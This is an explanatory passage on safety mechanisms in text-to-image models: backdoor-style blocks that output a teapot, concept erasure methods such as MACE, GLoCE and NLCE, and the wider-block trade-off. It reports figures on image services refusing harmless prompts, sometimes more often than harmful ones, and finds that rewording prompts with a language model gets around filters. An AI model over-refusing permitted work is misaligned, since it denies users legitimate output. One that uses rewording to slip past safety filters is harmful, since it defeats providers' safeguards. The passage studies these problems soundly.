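Even with this compromise, the block often makes harmless images less similar to the creator's pictures. Wu and colleagues found that similarity fell in all four cases on Latent Diffusion, by 0.023 to 0.041. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it fell in two cases and rose slightly in the other two. The largest loss in their main test was in the nudity case on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where similarity fell from 0.8501 to 0.7960, or by about 6%.

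A lower average could mean that all the images look slightly less like the subject, or that a few harmless prompts produce a teapot. When the backdoor triggers in the nudity case, similarity to the subject is about 0.47. If one in seven harmless images were a teapot, that alone would explain the drop:

(6/7) × 0.85 + (1/7) × 0.47 ≈ 0.80

However, a teapot would also match a harmless prompt poorly, so teapots would have lowered the average match with the prompt, which didn't fall (it went from 0.2792 to 0.2804). It is more likely that most images lost a little likeness. Users would find this less annoying than getting a teapot one time in seven, but it affects most pictures.

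### How often filters refuse harmless prompts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*OVERT*, 2025) measured over-blocking on complete image services. They had a language model write harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused that prompt, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it. The full collection has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, and the researchers also made harmful counterparts for some.

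The table gives the share of prompts each system refused. The main test used 200 harmless prompts per category, or 100 for the web version of DALL·E 3.

| System | Harmless prompts, all categories | Harmless prompts, sexual content | Harmful prompts, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3 (programming interface) | 18.5% | 34.0% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 48.6% |
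| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3 (web) | 51.7% | 36.5% | 76.3% |

Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, so systems that are stricter with harmful requests tend to be stricter with harmless ones too. But DALL·E 3, accessed through its API, refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones. A better filter can therefore improve both figures, and a defender should look for one before making a poor filter stricter.

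A strict model can also refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. For illegal activities, the web version of DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. A plausible reason is that a prompt about a crime in a video game can contain more alarming words than one that describes a real crime.

These figures don't measure prompt filters alone. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX1.1-Pro used image checks, while DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3 check both prompts and images. The prompts are also much harder than average, because Cheng and colleagues first ran them through another model and kept those it refused often. The services would therefore refuse a smaller share of ordinary users' requests.

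*AtelierEval* (2026) compares how well people and language models write image prompts. Of its 7,200 prompts, a filter based on GPT-5.2 flagged two and the image model Flux-Pro refused five. People checked all seven cases and found them harmless. That is a false refusal rate of less than 0.1%, but few of the prompts were probably near a forbidden subject.

A low average does little for users who work with such subjects. According to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, the image model GPT image 2 refused a prompt for a game map about escaping from a mental hospital. This single case from October 2026 doesn't provide a rate, but it shows that over-blocking also affects recent models. The test collection in *InGuard* includes harmless prompts close to a risk category because false alarms are most likely there. Its prompts come from descriptions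 of real images, so they may be more realistic than those a language model invents.

Users can sometimes get a harmless request accepted by rewording it. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts of the types that are refused, and the web version of DALL·E 3 went from refusing 74% of prompts about illegal activities to refusing 3%. But human judges found that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66% kept their meaning, but Imagen 3 still refused about half the rewritten prompts. A user whose request is wrongly refused may therefore have to accept a different picture from the one they wanted.

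### Why erasing one concept damages others

Concept erasure doesn't refuse a harmless prompt, but it can make the model draw the wrong thing. A simplified calculation shows why related concepts suffer most. Let f be a vector of length 1 that stands for the concept to erase, and let n be another vector of length 1 for a related concept. If the software removes everything in the direction of f, n becomes

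n − (n · f) f

The component of this result along the original n is 1 − (n · f)². If the cosine similarity between the two concepts is 0.8, 0.36 remains (1 − 0.64), and if it is 0.3, 0.91 remains. Erasing one dog breed can therefore damage another breed badly while leaving teapots almost unchanged.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured this damage with flowers and dogs. They erased one type of flower or dog at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a classifier to check whether the model could still draw the erased type and the others. Before erasure, accuracy was 100% for both. The table shows the results for the camellia and the Chesapeake Bay retriever. A good method would score low on the erased type and high on the others.

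| Method | Camellia (erased) | Other flowers | Chesapeake Bay retriever (erased) | Other dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 4% | 54% | 0% | 43% |
| UCE | 32% | 58% | 4% | 49% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 8% | 63% | 24% | 50% |
| GLoCE | 92% | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| NLCE | 12% | 84% | 16% | 79% |

MACE removed the retriever completely, but the classifier then recognized only 43% of the other dogs. GLoCE, which tries to edit only the part of the picture that shows the concept, preserved more of the other dogs but left the retriever recognizable in 84% of the images.

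NLCE is Shi and colleagues' own method. Before editing, the software searches a large collection, such as Wikipedia titles, for concepts close to the one it will erase. It then removes the erased concept's direction and puts back the part that overlaps with those neighbours. In the simplified example, the result for n is

n − (n · f) f + (n · f)² n

At a similarity of 0.8, this raises the component along n from 0.36 to 1. The actual method adjusts how strongly it removes and restores each direction, then uses two more steps to find and delete remaining traces in the image.

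The results are promising, but even NLCE lost about a fifth of the other dogs. The figures for erased types are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a sample of only 25 images per type, so differences of one or two images may be due to chance. Telling dog breeds apart is also an unusually hard test, and most users wouldn't mind getting a slightly wrong breed. Such confusion matters more if a model that can no longer draw nudity also has trouble with medical illustrations or classical sculpture.

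Shi and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one score, the harmonic mean of how much of the target disappears and how much of the rest remains. For the camellia, NLCE scores 86.1 out of 100, while GLoCE scores only 14.5 because it leaves the flower almost intact. The score weights both goals equally, but a defender may care much more about one of them.

### How wide should a block reach?

A defender can catch more synonyms by extending the block to words further from the censored one. But any cutoff distance that catches every synonym will also block some harmless words, because a harmless word can be closer to the censored word than a rare synonym is. The nearest neighbours of "apple", for example, include both "apples" and "egg".

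As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow setting, its filter blocks 70 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. With a wider setting, it blocks 85 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones. The wider setting therefore blocks 15 more harmful requests and 300 more harmless ones, or 20 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. This ratio rises as harmful requests become rarer, even if the filter doesn't change.

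How many harmless pictures it is acceptable to lose depends on the harm the forbidden ones could do. If the forbidden picture is a fake nude of a private person, one success can cause serious harm, and a wide block is reasonable even if it spoils some beach pictures. If the creator of an Eiffel Tower file wants to prevent fake news about a fire, a wide block could also spoil pictures of fireworks and sunsets, which are common requests, and make the file much less attractive. Cheng and colleagues also point out that there is no universal definition of a harmful prompt. They give the example of a provider that allows pictures based on copyrighted works only if the author is dead.

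Blocking a wider set of related terms causes less disruption when the block applies to fewer prompts. If a creator blocks both swimwear and nudity for S*, users can still generate images of other people at the beach. A prompt filter that blocked the same terms would affect every user of the service, and erasing those concepts from the model would remove them from every picture it makes.

Training on harmless counterexamples, as Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did, can also keep the block from catching harmless prompts that are close to the blocked ones. A single pseudo-word can hold fewer of these exceptions than a filter or an encoder can.

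The most practical approach for a creator is to list harmless prompts that users are likely to write, including some close to the censored words, and generate images from them before publishing the file. If "S* at sunset" produces a teapot, the creator can shorten the list of censored words, use more vectors or retrain with different settings.
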